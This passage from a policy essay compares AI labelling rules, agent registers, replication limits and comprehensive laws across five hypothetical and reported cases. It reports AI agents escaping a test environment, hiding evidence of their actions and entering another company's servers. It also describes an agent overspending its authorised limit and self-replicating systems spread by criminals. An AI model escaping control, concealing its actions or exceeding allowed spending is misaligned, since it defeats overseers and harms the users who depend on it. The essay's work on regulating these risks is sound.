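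The survey deserves only moderate weight. It predates the wide use of agents and the incidents of 2026, and only six of its 76 respondents came from industry. Above all, the researchers asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. Those assumptions remove the difficulties that determine whether an agency can enforce a measure next year. The answers show what experts would want from a capable regulator, which isn't necessarily what a government should do first.

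### Five cases

The last column covers the EU AI Act and the American state laws together.

| Case | Labelling rule | Agent register | Replication limit | Comprehensive law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fake video with a label | Reveals the AI origin | Nothing | Nothing | Same duty to label; bans some fakes outright |
| A fake from an open-weight model | Can punish a professional who omits the label | Nothing | Nothing | Very little |
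| A consumer agent that overspends | Reveals that the buyer is an AI | May prevent the purchase; reveals who is responsible | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| A developer's agents escape a test | Nothing | Very little | Applies only if they copy themselves | May reveal the escape and punish carelessness |
| Criminals spread a copying system | Nothing | May make servers harder to rent | Slows the spread; punishes the criminals | Might delay the model they use |

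Suppose a campaign group publishes a properly labelled fake video of a mayor taking a bribe. Viewers can see from the label what they are watching, and if some believe it anyway, the mayor can sue for defamation. The AI Act adds little here, because its main provision on deepfakes, Article 50, also relies on labelling. But if the fake shows the mayor naked, the Act is much stronger. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. A label is no defence, which is sensible because the image harms its victim even if it fools nobody.

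Now suppose someone makes the bribery video at home with an open-weight model. The file carries no mark, and in the EU a private individual doesn't have to label it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, but the ability to make a convincing fake video of a mayor is not one of them. No measure in the table works well in this case, and punishment depends on the police finding the person who made the video.

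When an agent overspends, registration helps more than the comprehensive laws do, which reverses the usual ranking. For example, a traveller allows an agent to spend €300 and it buys a €900 ticket. If the agent's registration includes a signed spending limit and the airline checks it, the sale doesn't go through. If the airline doesn't check, it can at least find the company behind the agent. The AI Act doesn't list buying tickets as high-risk, and the state laws cover catastrophes, so ordinary contract and consumer law would have to determine who pays the extra €600.

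Existing comprehensive AI laws are a poor fit for the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far it applies to an unreleased research model. California's law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that this clause applies to OpenAI's agents because they hid evidence of their actions.

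Even then, the deadline matters. If California's 15 days ran from OpenAI's security alert of 19 July, the report would have been due on 3 August, long after the public knew. If they ran from the earlier warning of 27 June, it would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's servers. New York's 72 hours, had they applied then, would have ended on 30 June if counted from the same warning. A short deadline with a low threshold might have stopped the attack, whereas a report under a long deadline would have come too late to prevent it.

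Criminals who spread a self-replicating AI system won't label or register it. A limit on replication would slow the spread and punish the people who started it. The June executive order already directs the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. A licensing law could prevent harm earlier by stopping developers from publishing models that can carry out such break-ins. But it would only work on developers within its jurisdiction, and criminals can use a model from a country with no such law or one that is already on thousands of hard drives.

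### Do quick steps build the ability to regulate?

One argument for starting small is that institutions take a long time to build. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive or how best to govern it, and that governments which wait to find out will have no time left to hire and learn. They recommend preparing now with reporting duties, protected channels for whistleblowers, testing capacity and definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They think these steps would cost taxpayers money but hardly burden companies.

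Recent experience supports them. Europe had a detailed law but had to postpone much of it because the standards and supervisors weren't ready. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico that the US government had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts it needed, leaving it with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models, PYMNTS reports. Even the voluntary order has some value on this view. According to an analysis in Just Security, the order's classified benchmark is a foundation for compulsory review, but the administration weakened that foundation by refusing to make it binding.

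But an agency that enforces a small rule learns only the skills that rule requires. An inspector who spends two years checking watermarks will learn about image files, but not how to tell whether a model can help make a weapon. A replication limit teaches more, because its incident reports and cloud drills show an agency how dangerous systems behave and whom to call. An agent register falls between the two. Winter and Bullock also say that virtually anything that even marginally improves the odds of a good outcome is worth doing. That argument would justify nearly every proposed measure, so it doesn't help an agency with the budget for only two decide which to choose.

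### Do they use up the will to do more?

Critics worry that legislators will pass a labelling law, tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and do nothing more. They can point to California, where Newsom signed the AI Transparency Act in September 2024 and vetoed SB 1047 ten days later. A modest law can also do direct harm if it forbids stronger ones. The House and Senate drafts would both override state laws, so a weak federal compromise could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

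The best evidence on the other side also comes from California, where Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto, so the labelling law had at most delayed the broader one. One state's history can't settle the matter, and we can't observe the laws that legislatures would have written if they hadn't been distracted. The danger from overriding state law is more concrete and easier to avoid. A labelling or registration law can state that it sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further on the same subject and on everything else. A fixed review date would also help, because legislators would have to revisit the subject even if voters had lost interest.

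### Does only comprehensive law reach dangerous development?

If the worst risks arise while a company is training and testing a model, rules about products come too late, as labels and registers would have in July. Supporters of licensing conclude that a government must be able to inspect a developer's internal work and stop it, and some developers partly agree. Rozenshtein quotes Dario Amodei, who argued in an essay published days before the export letter that the government should have the power "to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky.

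This is the best argument against relying on the three measures, and for training and internal use it is largely correct. That doesn't mean the remedy has to be a comprehensive law. Existing broad laws cover internal testing poorly, as the escape case shows. A short statute could require the largest developers to report within 72 hours whenever an agent leaves its test environment, even if no one is hurt, and would meet every condition for a near-term measure. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI asks for something similar, with compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use their models internally. A narrow statute can't easily provide for a reasoned decision that a model is too dangerous to train or release. This part of comprehensive law has no quick substitute because it requires evaluators, standards and appeals.

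### Is existing law enough?

Fraud, defamation, hacking and breach of contract are already illegal, whether or not AI is involved. New duties cost money, and some will be out of date before they take effect. An opponent of all new rules can also point out that in June 2026 the government used regulations written for other purposes to remove two of the world's most powerful models from the market in one evening.

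The June episode weakens that case. The government had the power to switch a model off but no agreed test for when to use that power, and it reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other companies' models with comparable abilities. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the wider pattern as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Developers can't comply in advance without a set standard. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review, and perhaps keep a power to overrule the restriction, all of which would require a statute.

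Existing law comes closer to being enough for harms with a victim and a culprit. A person whose agent was defrauded, or a company whose server was hacked, already has legal remedies if someone can identify who was responsible. Labels and registers can help with that identification, so they would mostly make existing laws easier to use. As with self-replication, the argument that existing law is enough fails for unintended harm and for precautions that no current law requires.
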